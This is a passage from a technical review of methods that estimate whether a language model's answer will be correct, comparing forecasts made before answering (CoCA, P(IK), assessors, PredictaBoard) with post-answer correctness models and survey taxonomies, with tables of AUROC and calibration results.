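Three Qwen2.5 models were trained only on mathematics problems and tested on mathematics, code and factual questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the original models' stated confidence, for a small neural network that reads hidden states (the probe), and for CoCA.

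| Model | Method | Mathematics | Code | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Original model | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 1.5B | Probe | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1.5B | CoCA | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3B | Original model | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 3B | Probe | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 3B | CoCA | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 7B | Original model | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 7B | Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 7B | CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

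On mathematics, the probe was almost as well calibrated as CoCA. CoCA did better on subjects outside its training data, except on factual questions with the largest model, where the probe did better. Compared with reinforcement learning for right answers alone, CoCA's accuracy on mathematics was 2 to 3 points lower, and the smallest model's accuracy on code was 47% instead of 57%.

Using the 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues also compared CoCA with two methods that need an answer first, majority voting and RLCR. Majority voting uses majority agreement as its confidence. With CoCA, the model wrote about 10 tokens before its confidence was available on every dataset.

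| Dataset | Voting AUROC | RLCR AUROC | CoCA AUROC | Voting tokens | RLCR tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 3,266 | 392 |
| MATH-500 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 7,229 | 728 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 14,375 | 1,074 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 13,326 | 1,168 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1,945 | 220 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 2,047 | 198 |
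| SimpleQA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2,322 | 132 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1,049 | 112 |

CoCA's AUROC averages 0.73 over the four mathematics datasets, well below 0.85 for RLCR and 0.80 for voting. But two of those datasets, the AIME sets, have only 30 problems each, and the models solved between one and six of them, so AUROC on those sets is unreliable. Over the other six datasets, the averages are 0.73 for CoCA, 0.71 for RLCR and 0.75 for voting. On this evidence, a model trained to forecast its success can rank questions about as well as the same model trained to judge its answers, but slightly worse than voting. Voting also improves the answers, with 54% accuracy on mathematics compared with 50% for CoCA.

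The forecast saves tokens only if the system sometimes declines to answer because of it. Most of RLCR's tokens are the answer and its reasoning, and CoCA has to generate those too if the user wants an answer regardless of the forecast.

### When the model's knowledge changes

Developers often train a model further to add or correct facts. A forecast made for the old model may then be wrong for the new one. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens. "Feeling of knowing" is a psychology term for people's judgement of whether they know an answer. The paper measures it in a language model by asking the model whether it can answer the question correctly and computing the probability of "yes" relative to "no", much like Chen and colleagues' P(Yes).

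Training seven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions and answers raised accuracy in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but lowered the AUROC of the yes-or-no judgement in six. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance, while its accuracy rose by 12 points. In the other five, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.042, and two of those models had started near chance. Some of the trained models reported that they could not answer questions they had learned to answer, while the larger Qwen models tended to report that they could answer when they could not. Further training on the judgement itself raised the AUROC above its original level in every model and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

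One possible reason is that facts and judgements depend on different layers. Fu and colleagues corrupted the name of the subject in a question, then restored the correct hidden states one layer at a time to see where the original judgement returned. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring the states about two thirds of the way through the layers had the strongest effect. Earlier work with the same technique had located factual associations about one third of the way through. Training on facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgements mainly changed the late ones.

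In a larger experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 5,000 trivia questions and tested on 1,000 others. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the training questions from 68% to 87% but lowered it on the new ones from 67% to 55%. On the new questions, the AUROC of the judgement made before answering fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Methods that use the answer did little better on the updated model, with 0.54 for answer probability and 0.53 for semantic entropy. However, this update was partly harmful because it made the model worse at new trivia questions, although its scores on two broader tests of knowledge, MMLU and ARC-Easy, rose by about 3 points.

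Their remedy has three stages. The first teaches facts more gently, by training only on the corrected answer within responses the model wrote itself. This kept accuracy on the new questions at 68%, but the AUROC of the judgement still fell to 0.60. The second stage trains a separate set of added weights to judge whether the model can answer, using versions of the model saved at several points during the first stage. A later version may be able to answer a question that an earlier one could not, so these weights have to learn to track which questions the model can currently answer. This raised the AUROC to 0.77.

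The third stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write some reasoning, give its judgement, and then either answer or explain why it can't. The AUROC rose to 0.81, though the model now bases its judgement on its written reasoning as well as the question. EliCal, an existing method for training confidence, also reached 0.81 on the original model, so the full procedure restores good judgement after an update but doesn't surpass what was possible before.

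Fu and colleagues also ran the first two stages through three updates in a row, each with new trivia questions. When they trained the judgement weights only after the first update, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.78 and then to 0.75. When they retrained the weights after each update, the AUROC stayed at about 0.80.

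## The case for predicting success from outside the model

Most of the estimates described so far come from the model that answers the question. But anyone who has tested a model has a record of what it got right and wrong, and can train a separate predictor on that record. Supporters argue that the record is a better guide to success than the model's own report. The predictor also works with commercial models whose providers don't share probabilities or hidden states.

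*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) called such a predictor an assessor and proposed that every deployed AI system have one. Tests of AI systems usually produce an average score, which doesn't show which questions a system will get right. An assessor learns from the individual results instead. It estimates R̂(r | π, μ), the probability of a result r when a system with profile π faces a situation μ. For a language model, π could be its name and size, μ the prompt, and r either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong).

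### Building an assessor

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built an early assessor for data wrangling, which means converting dates, phone numbers and other entries into a standard format. Each prompt gave the language model up to ten worked examples and a new entry to convert. Each of the assessor's training records described the model, the prompt and the result. The prompt's description included the number of examples and 54 yes-or-no features of each piece of text, such as whether it contained digits or an "@" sign. A prompt with two examples has five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new entry) and therefore 270 of these features.

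The records covered four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 models from Google. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 194,000 records and tested it on 38,000 others. They put all the records for each entry in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the assessor could have learned from one model's failure that an entry was hard, and then been tested on the same entry.

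The assessor predicted the GPT-3 models' success almost as well as the probability the models assigned to their own output. Its AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the models' own probability, and the Brier scores were 0.135 and 0.110. The AUROC gap was widest for the largest model (0.917 and 0.944). Some of the assessor's success probably came from information about how many examples the prompt contained, since the largest GPT-3 got 56% of entries right with one example and almost 90% with ten.

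Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo later found, in a 2024 study cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, that assessors for more than 100 tasks outperformed the models' own confidence.

### Why assessors don't see the answer

The original reason for predicting success from outside the model was to save compute. A system that discards low-confidence answers has already used compute to generate them. Zhou and colleagues point out that an assessor can be several orders of magnitude smaller than the language model, so it needs little compute to screen out entries the model would probably get wrong.

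Pacchiardi and colleagues, who bar assessors from using answers in their PredictaBoard benchmark, add that a predictor can't be misled by an answer it never sees. They cite studies in which training on human feedback made models' outputs more persuasive to the people judging them. But those studies concern human judges, and a trained classifier may not be fooled in the same way. The rule also prevents a predictor from doing well simply by checking answers against an answer key, which nobody has for new questions.

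The price of the rule is that an assessor can't notice a slip in a particular answer.

### PredictaBoard

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that an unreliable system can still be useful if people can anticipate when it will work. PredictaBoard applies this idea to language models by scoring a model and an assessor as a pair. If the assessor were scored alone, it could get a perfect score by predicting failure every time for a model that always fails.

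The main measure is the predictably valid region, the share of questions that the accuracy-rejection curve allows the system to accept at a chosen error tolerance. Suppose model A gets 85 of 100 questions right, but its assessor forecasts 0.85 for every question. Model B gets only 70 right, but its assessor sorts the questions into three groups:

| Forecast for model B | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
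| 0.96 | 50 | 48 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 6 |

With model A, the system has to accept everything or nothing, and accepting everything gives 15% errors. With model B, accepting the top group gives 4% errors, and adding the middle group raises this to 6 errors in 70, or 8.6%. The regions are therefore:

| Error tolerance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 0% | 70% |
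| 5% | 0% | 50% |

Model A is the better choice for someone who can tolerate 20% errors, and useless for someone who can tolerate only 10%.

The benchmark contains the graded results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Researchers train an assessor on some of these questions and test it on others. They then test it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 mostly reasoning problems not used in training, to see whether its forecasts remain accurate on different material.

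As baselines, Pacchiardi and colleagues converted each question into numbers in four ways, from simple word counts to OpenAI's text embeddings, and trained three kinds of classifier on each version. Most of the 492 pairs of language model and assessor did about as well as guessing, and the best assessors had AUROCs of only about 0.7. The best pairs had sizeable regions at a tolerance of 20%, but these shrank sharply at 10% and were close to zero for every assessor below 5%. Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, and different pairs performed best.

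These figures describe models that newer ones have since replaced. The most accurate, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, got about 75% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and many of the others were small. The weak models were the hardest to forecast. Richer descriptions of the questions improved the forecasts for accurate models but worsened them for weak ones, which suggests that the weak models' assessors were memorising chance patterns in their training data.

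The errors of the best assessor for GPT-4o suggest that it had learned to rely on a question's length, topic and apparent difficulty. The questions on which it most confidently predicted success, but GPT-4o failed, were short and looked straightforward. The questions that GPT-4o got right despite the lowest forecasts were long, and many were about law or engineering. One of them, with a forecast of 0.35, concerned a shop owner who carried cash from Detroit to Canada without reporting it. Long legal questions may well be harder on average, but an assessor that relies on such cues will fail to predict when a model gets a simple question wrong.

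### Rating what a question demands

Describing questions by the abilities they require gave stronger results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A typical GSM8K problem needs about level 2 in quantitative reasoning, while a hard olympiad problem needs 4 or 5. The researchers added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, then trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict that model's success from the 19 numbers.

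*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compared this with two assessors that work from the question's text: a random forest using word embeddings and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs from a preprint of the study, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
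|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, an assessor can do well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. GPT-4o got 98.9% of one benchmark's questions right and 27.2% of another's, so knowing the benchmark helps a lot in predicting its success. New benchmarks are a better test, and on them the rated demands kept more of their predictive power than either text-based method. Predictions from the demands were still well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.04. But the AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model tested, fell from 0.853 to 0.710, and AUROC generally fell more for reasoning models than for others. The preprint attributes this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make reasoning models fail.

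Training the random forest took 4 seconds per language model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned Llama. However, the assessor needs 18 ratings from GPT-4o to make a forecast for each new question. Getting those ratings may cost more than letting a small model answer, which would undermine the original reason for using an assessor.

### One predictor for many models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, dropped the rule that the predictor can't see the answer. Their predictor is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They give it the name of the model that answered (the target), the question and the full response, and ask it whether the response is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to "yes". The method resembles P(True), but the researchers first fine-tune the predictor on graded responses, and the target is usually a different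 model.

A specific correctness model learns from about 10,000 graded responses by one target. A generalized correctness model (GCM) learns from the responses of eight targets to the same questions. These targets had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Most experiments used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, but the targets wrote free-form responses averaging 198 tokens. A judge model with access to the right answers graded them.

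Before training on many targets, Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own success. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own results and each other's. The predictor received only the question in one version of the test, and both the question and the response in the other. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
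|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

With the response visible, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knows more of the right answers (it got 83.5% of MMLU questions right, and Llama got 78.3%). Qwen was also better at judging Llama's answers than its own. When a model judges its own answer, it relies on the same knowledge it used to write it, so its judgment adds less new information than when it judges another model's answer. A comparison of five smaller models, done without training, showed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, including itself, but its AUROC was lowest for its own answers (0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 for the other models' answers).

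Hiding the response removes most of this advantage, because the predictor no longer has an answer to check. Qwen and Llama then predicted each target with nearly equal accuracy, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged access to their own correctness. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because Qwen predicted its own results with 83.1% accuracy, about what it would have scored by always predicting success.

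Models may have a small advantage in predicting their own results. Without the response, Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's on Qwen's own results but only 0.006 higher on Llama's. In two comparisons of smaller models, the better predictor's lead was also larger on its own results (0.025 against 0.007, and 0.042 against 0.032). These differences may be noise, since two runs in which Qwen2.5-7B predicted its own results gave AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730. But Kadavath and colleagues had also found a modest advantage for one of the two models they compared, so it isn't settled whether the advantage is real.

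If another model can predict a model's success about as well as the model itself can, one predictor can serve many models. The next table compares the GCM with each target's own untrained P(True) and with a specific correctness model trained on that target. The GCM's training data included Llama3-70B but not the other two targets.

| Target | P(True) AUROC | Specific AUROC | GCM AUROC | P(True) ECE | Specific ECE | GCM ECE |
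|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.803 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The GCM is far better than P(True) for two of the three targets. It has only 8 billion parameters, but one of the models it assesses has 70 billion. For the third target, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the gap in AUROC is only 0.016. The comparison also favours the GCM, which was trained on tens of thousands of graded answers, while P(True) uses none. The results therefore show that graded answers are useful, but not that a model's own signals would be worse after the same training.

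The GCM also had a higher AUROC than the specific models for all eight training targets, by 0.041 on average. It predicted Qwen3-8B's results better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 versus 0.835). A GCM trained on six targets also did better than the specific models on Spider, a set of problems that ask for SQL database queries. Some of the GCM's lead came from training on eight times as many examples as each specific model. When Xiao and colleagues let both kinds of model train until they stopped improving, the lead for Llama3.1-8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

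The better ranking helps a system choose which answers to use. At an error tolerance of 5%, the GCM allowed 30.0% more coverage of Llama3-70B's answers than the confidence of Llama3-70B itself did, and 10.8% more than the specific model.

A predictor can also use a record without being trained on it. For each new question, Xiao and colleagues found the five most similar past questions and put them into the prompt, along with the target's responses and their grades. With these examples, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's stated confidence in Gemma3-27B's answers rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve. This method takes about 2.6 seconds per question, compared with about 0.125 seconds for the GCM.

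### What the question, the answer and its wording contribute

A predictor that reads the whole response could be using several kinds of information. To separate them, Xiao and colleagues trained versions that predicted Llama3.1-8B's success from the question alone, the question and the chosen letter, or the question and the full response.

| What the predictor sees | Specific AUROC | GCM AUROC | Specific accuracy | GCM accuracy |
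|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 | 70.4% | 72.0% |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 | 79.2% | 82.0% |

The question alone raises the GCM's AUROC from 0.5 to 0.781. With only the question, the predictor can use only patterns in which kinds of question the target tends to get wrong. The GCM does better than the specific model here, which suggests that many of the same questions are hard for different models.

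The answer letter adds 0.071, because the predictor can now compare the answer with its own information about the subject. The rest of the response adds another 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the full response also contains explanations and, for mathematics, the working, so part of the gain may come from the reasoning in them.

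The predictor performs almost as well without being told which model gave the answer. When Xiao and colleagues removed the target's name from the version that sees the answer letter, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the specific model's 0.810. The letter reveals little about which model chose it, so the predictor must have relied mostly on patterns that many models share and on what it had itself learned about the subject. This weakens the claim that a good forecast depends on the record of the particular model. A record of how models in general fail seems to account for most of the predictor's performance, at least for these models and for questions the predictor can often answer itself.

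### Moving to new questions

The GCM generalized to Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B without training on any of their answers. It generalized less well to new datasets, which Xiao and colleagues tested by training it on MMLU and evaluating it on Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.839 | 0.155 | 82.7% |
| Specific model trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 | 84.4% |
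| GCM trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 | 82.8% |
| The same GCM, recalibrated | 0.896 | 0.031 | 84.4% |

The GCM ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, but its probabilities didn't match how often the answers were right. Recalibration corrects this by learning a curve from old scores to observed frequencies. For example, if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the curve maps 0.9 to 0.8. Learning the curve required only 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers. Recalibration doesn't improve the order of the scores, so it could not have fixed a bad ranking.

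Training on both datasets at once is another remedy. For Llama3.1-8B, a GCM trained this way had a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA than one trained on TriviaQA alone (0.910 versus 0.905). But its ECE was also higher (0.046 versus 0.029), so a user might still want to recalibrate it.

TriviaQA and MMLU both test knowledge that Qwen3-8B largely shares with the targets, so transferring between them is easier than transferring from academic questions to reasoning problems, as PredictaBoard's assessors had to do. Those assessors also had to make their predictions without seeing any answers.

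### Two separate distinctions

The GCM is a post-answer method, but it is not intrinsic, because a separate model makes the estimate. Whether a predictor is inside or outside the model is a separate question from whether it works before or after the answer. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, classifying signals by whether they come from the model's internals, several samples or an external judge, and separately by whether they are available before the model writes any code. The early signals can reflect an ambiguous or difficult request, but not a bug in the program the model later writes.

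| | Inside the model | Outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the answer** | P(IK), Internal Confidence, CoCA, probes at the end of the question | Assessors, including correctness models that see only the question |
| **After the answer** | Token probabilities, P(True), stated confidence, agreement among samples, probes at the answer | Specific and generalized correctness models that see the answer |

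PredictaBoard's rule, which follows the rows of this table rather than the columns, forbids the use of answers but allows hidden states from the model's reading of the question. Probes at the end of the question could therefore compete with assessors that use only the text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the two, and their hidden-state direction usually did better than the text-only assessors on new factual datasets.

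The columns are less clear-cut than the rows. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to judge its own answers, the predictor started as a copy of the target but became a separate model as its weights changed. P(IK) is ambiguous in the same way because it also involves retraining the whole model.

The GCM's AUROC of 0.890 for Llama3.1-8B was measured with the answer as part of the input, so it is evidence for checking answers with a separate model. Predicting success without generating the answer requires the question-only version, whose AUROC was 0.781.

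## How surveys classify the methods

Surveys of uncertainty quantification mostly don't sort methods by when the estimate is made or which model makes it. Liang and colleagues sort earlier surveys by the question each addresses: what uncertainty is, which source produces it, when it arises, or how to estimate it. "When" here refers to the stage of a model's training or use, not to whether the model has answered yet. For example, a survey in this group by Beigi and colleagues (2024) follows a model from pretraining through instruction tuning to inference and output.

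### Grouping by how a method computes its score

Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues divide the methods into four classes in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*. Token-level methods use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, self-verbalized methods use the confidence the model states, and semantic-similarity methods compare the meanings of several answers. The fourth class is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Shorinwa and colleagues included it because they thought it promising, although researchers had rarely applied it to uncertainty.

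The classes roughly indicate what access to the model a method needs, but not whether it needs an answer. The survey puts P(IK) among the token-level methods and describes its value as "the confidence of the LLM in its response". Kadavath and colleagues read that value at the last token of the question, before there was any response, so anyone relying on the survey's description would mistake a forecast for a judgement of a particular answer. The survey also puts semantic entropy probes under semantic similarity, although they don't compare answers once trained.

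Xia and colleagues also sort the methods into four families. Their "verbalizing" family is stated confidence, and their "latent information" family combines token probabilities, P(True) and hidden states. They split methods that compare several answers into consistency-based methods, which measure how similar the answers are, and semantic clustering, which groups them by meaning. The distinction between these two is not sharp, because counting the distinct meanings among the answers also requires grouping them, but Xia and colleagues list it as a consistency-based method.

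Xia and colleagues leave out methods that need extra data or changes to the model, which excludes P(IK), trained probes and assessors. A training-free forecast such as Chen and colleagues' Internal Confidence would meet those conditions, but it still fits none of the categories because Xia and colleagues describe uncertainty estimation as starting when the model generates a response.

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) classify methods by their general approach, whether they need multiple samples, what access they require and whether they need training. This is more useful to someone choosing a method than a classification by approach alone, because two methods with the same approach can differ greatly in the samples, access and training they need. They also separate scores for a query from scores for a query-answer pair. This doesn't match the distinction between scores computed before and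 after answering, because semantic entropy is a score for a query but requires the model to generate answers first.

### Whether the families differ in accuracy

If these families reflected real differences in quality, methods in the same family should succeed and fail together. Xia and colleagues tested semantic entropy and 11 other methods on five datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote and graded the answers, so some of its mistakes may have affected both the answers and the grades.

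The latent information family had some of the best and worst results. On the multiple-choice science questions of SciQ, P(True) did well, but perplexity was close to chance. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which makes it another form of the length-normalised probability. Rejecting the answers with the highest perplexity lowered accuracy, which was about 95% before any were rejected. INSIDE, which belongs to the same family and measures how far the hidden states of several answers spread out, did worse than chance on GSM8K.

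The form of the question seemed to matter more. Stated confidence did best on TruthfulQA, which Xia and colleagues used in multiple-choice form, but was among the worst methods on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. On TriviaQA and GSM8K, semantic entropy was jointly best with a consistency-based method that averages the entailment probabilities between answers. Both did poorly on SimpleQA, so whether a method was classed as consistency-based or as semantic clustering made little difference here.

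A ranking from one 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for others. Shorinwa and colleagues cite one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities and another that found the reverse. Differences in prompts may be one reason for such conflicts. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing the prompt used to compute the token probabilities often changed which method was better.

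Other comparisons hold more of these conditions fixed or cover more tasks. A 2025 benchmark by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues is built on LM-Polygraph, a software framework that runs many uncertainty methods in the same way. The benchmark covers eleven text-generation tasks, groups methods by family and required access, and measures both ranking and calibration. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* is a systematic review with a smaller experiment on six methods and two datasets. It treats calibration as a way to mitigate bad confidence scores and describes itself as the first dedicated review of calibration methods for language models. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 2024 survey of confidence estimation and calibration by Geng and colleagues, which both Xia and colleagues and Liang and colleagues discuss.

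### Grouping by where the uncertainty comes from

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories, based on what makes an answer doubtful. Input uncertainty comes from a vague question, reasoning uncertainty from a mistake in the reasoning, parameter uncertainty from a gap in the training data, and prediction uncertainty from the randomness of sampling. The survey also records how much computation each method needs.

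This grouping helps decide what to do about a doubtful answer. If the question is vague, the system can ask what the user meant, and if the model lacks a fact, the system can search for it. The grouping is less informative as a way of sorting methods. Of the 35 entries in the survey's table of methods, 21 come under prediction uncertainty alone, including perplexity, P(True) and semantic entropy. These measure different things, and each can respond to several causes. For example, a gap in the training data may make the sampled answers vary.

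P(IK) has no entry in this table. Apart from fine-tuning, the table's classes of computation are based on rounds of generation, so a method that generates nothing does not fit them well. Input uncertainty refers to ambiguity, not to estimates made from the question alone. Its methods rephrase or clarify the question, or change the examples that come with it, and then compare the resulting answers.

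Liu and colleagues proposed their four sources to improve on an older division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that no amount of training data would remove, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was asked for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 and answered 6. The correct digit is 5, and more training could have corrected the error.

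The usual mathematical version treats the model's parameters θ as uncertain and splits the entropy of the answer y to a question x into two terms:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The first term, the average entropy that remains when the parameters are known, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, represents epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much knowing the parameters would reduce the entropy.

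Suppose two versions of a model are equally plausible given the training data. If each gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it is in the first term. If one version always answers Canberra and the other always answers Sydney, the total is the same, but all of it is in the second term.

The first objection to using this formula for language models is practical, because it needs a probability distribution over billions of parameters and users normally have one fixed set, often hidden from them. Researchers approximate the distribution by training several sets of small additional weights or by randomly switching off parts of the network. With only one set of parameters, the second term is zero, so the formula counts all the variation in the answers as aleatoric. If a model sometimes answers Canberra and sometimes Sydney when asked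 for Australia's capital, the formula would then assign it no epistemic uncertainty, even though the answers vary only because the model lacks a fact.

The boundary also depends on what information the model could get. Liu and colleagues call the vagueness of "What is the capital of this country?" aleatoric because even a perfect model couldn't resolve it. But if the model can ask "Which country?", the answer removes the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman made the general point in a 2021 paper that Liang and colleagues cite. Two classes that overlap when a classifier sees one feature may become separable when it sees a second, so uncertainty that seemed irreducible can be reduced. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard definitions contradict each other when applied to agents that interact with users.

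What counts as an answer matters too. Xia and colleagues describe GSM8K as having high aleatoric uncertainty because a model can write out the steps in many ways. But each problem has one right answer, so this variation is mostly in the steps. If "answer" means only the final number, much of this uncertainty may disappear.

Shorinwa and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all keep the division between the two types of uncertainty, but Liu and colleagues consider it insufficient. Two of the four sources of uncertainty they identify, reasoning and prediction, mix both types. The dispute is less important for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because neither type is a probability that the answer is correct.

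### Grouping by where in the model the score is read

Liang and colleagues classify methods by the point in the model's computation where they take their information. They distinguish four levels, which they call lenses:

| Level | What a method reads |
|---|---|
| Structural | What each component adds to the hidden state |
| Representational | The hidden state |
| Distributional | The probabilities of the next token |
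| Semantical | The probabilities of different meanings |

The structural level consists of attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process each token's vector separately. A model's stated confidence belongs to the semantical level because it is expressed in the text the model generates.

The levels follow the order of the computation, from the components' contributions to the meanings of the answers. Liang and colleagues prove that each level determines the next but can't be recovered from it, so each step loses information.

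Each step loses some information. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and one component adds (3, 1) while another adds (1, 1). The hidden state is then (4, 2), but adding (2, 2) and (2, 0) would give the same result, so the sum doesn't show what each component contributed. The model then rescales the hidden state to a standard size before computing token probabilities, so (4, 2) and (2, 1) give the same probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning loses their wording.

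Lost information matters only if the thing being estimated depends on it. Liang and colleagues argue that determining whether a model took an answer from a document in the prompt or from memory requires the structural level, because the later levels no longer show what each component contributed. Whether the answer is correct depends on what it means, so any of the four levels can be used. The choice then depends on the resources required, since reading meanings usually takes several samples, while reading hidden states usually takes graded answers to train a probe.

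This proof can't show whether it is better to estimate before or after answering, because it compares the four levels at the same position in the same text. The hidden state at the end of the question is computed before the answer is randomly sampled, so the token probabilities of the finished answer can carry information about the answer that this hidden state lacks. The proof also covers only what information is present, which a practical classifier may be unable to extract.

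Liang and colleagues measured how much information about correctness each level adds by training classifiers to predict whether answers were right. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. One of these, PopQA, asks for facts about particular people and things, including obscure ones. The first classifier used only features of how the answers varied in meaning, such as semantic entropy, computed from the greedy answer and 20 samples. Each later classifier added the features of another level. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the three models.

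| Information available | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| Also the hidden state | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| Also component updates | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

The averages rise at every step, as the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence for the theory because a classifier given additional information should rarely do worse, whatever that information is. The size of the gains is more informative, and the gains are small. Adding everything else in the model to 20 samples yields a gain of about 0.025 on TriviaQA and less than 0.01 on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. The structural features were compressed summaries, so a better method might find more at the structural level.

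Adding the hidden state raised the AUROC most for the instruction-tuned Qwen on PopQA, from 0.929 to 0.965. For the base version, it rose only from 0.906 to 0.912. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. On questions where the model writes its own answer, the hidden state helped most with wrong answers that the model gave confidently.

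They also examined what is lost between the hidden state and the token probabilities by splitting the hidden state into a part that strongly affects the next token and a part that barely affects it. On TriviaQA, the weak part made up 22% of the squared length of the hidden state in Qwen and 4% in Llama. A classifier given only the weak part predicted correctness well, but one given both parts did hardly better than one given only the strong part. This is evidence that the weak part holds little extra information about these models' errors.

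All of these features came from the answers, including the hidden state, which came from the answer's last token. The experiment therefore doesn't test estimates made from the question alone.

### Where estimates from the question alone belong

None of these schemes has a category for predicting success before the model answers. The table shows how three of the schemes classify six methods.

| Method | Shorinwa and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | When it is available |
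|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token-level | Latent information | Distributional | After the answer |
| P(True) | Token-level | Latent information | Distributional | After the answer |
| Stated confidence | Self-verbalized | Verbalizing | Semantical | Before or after |
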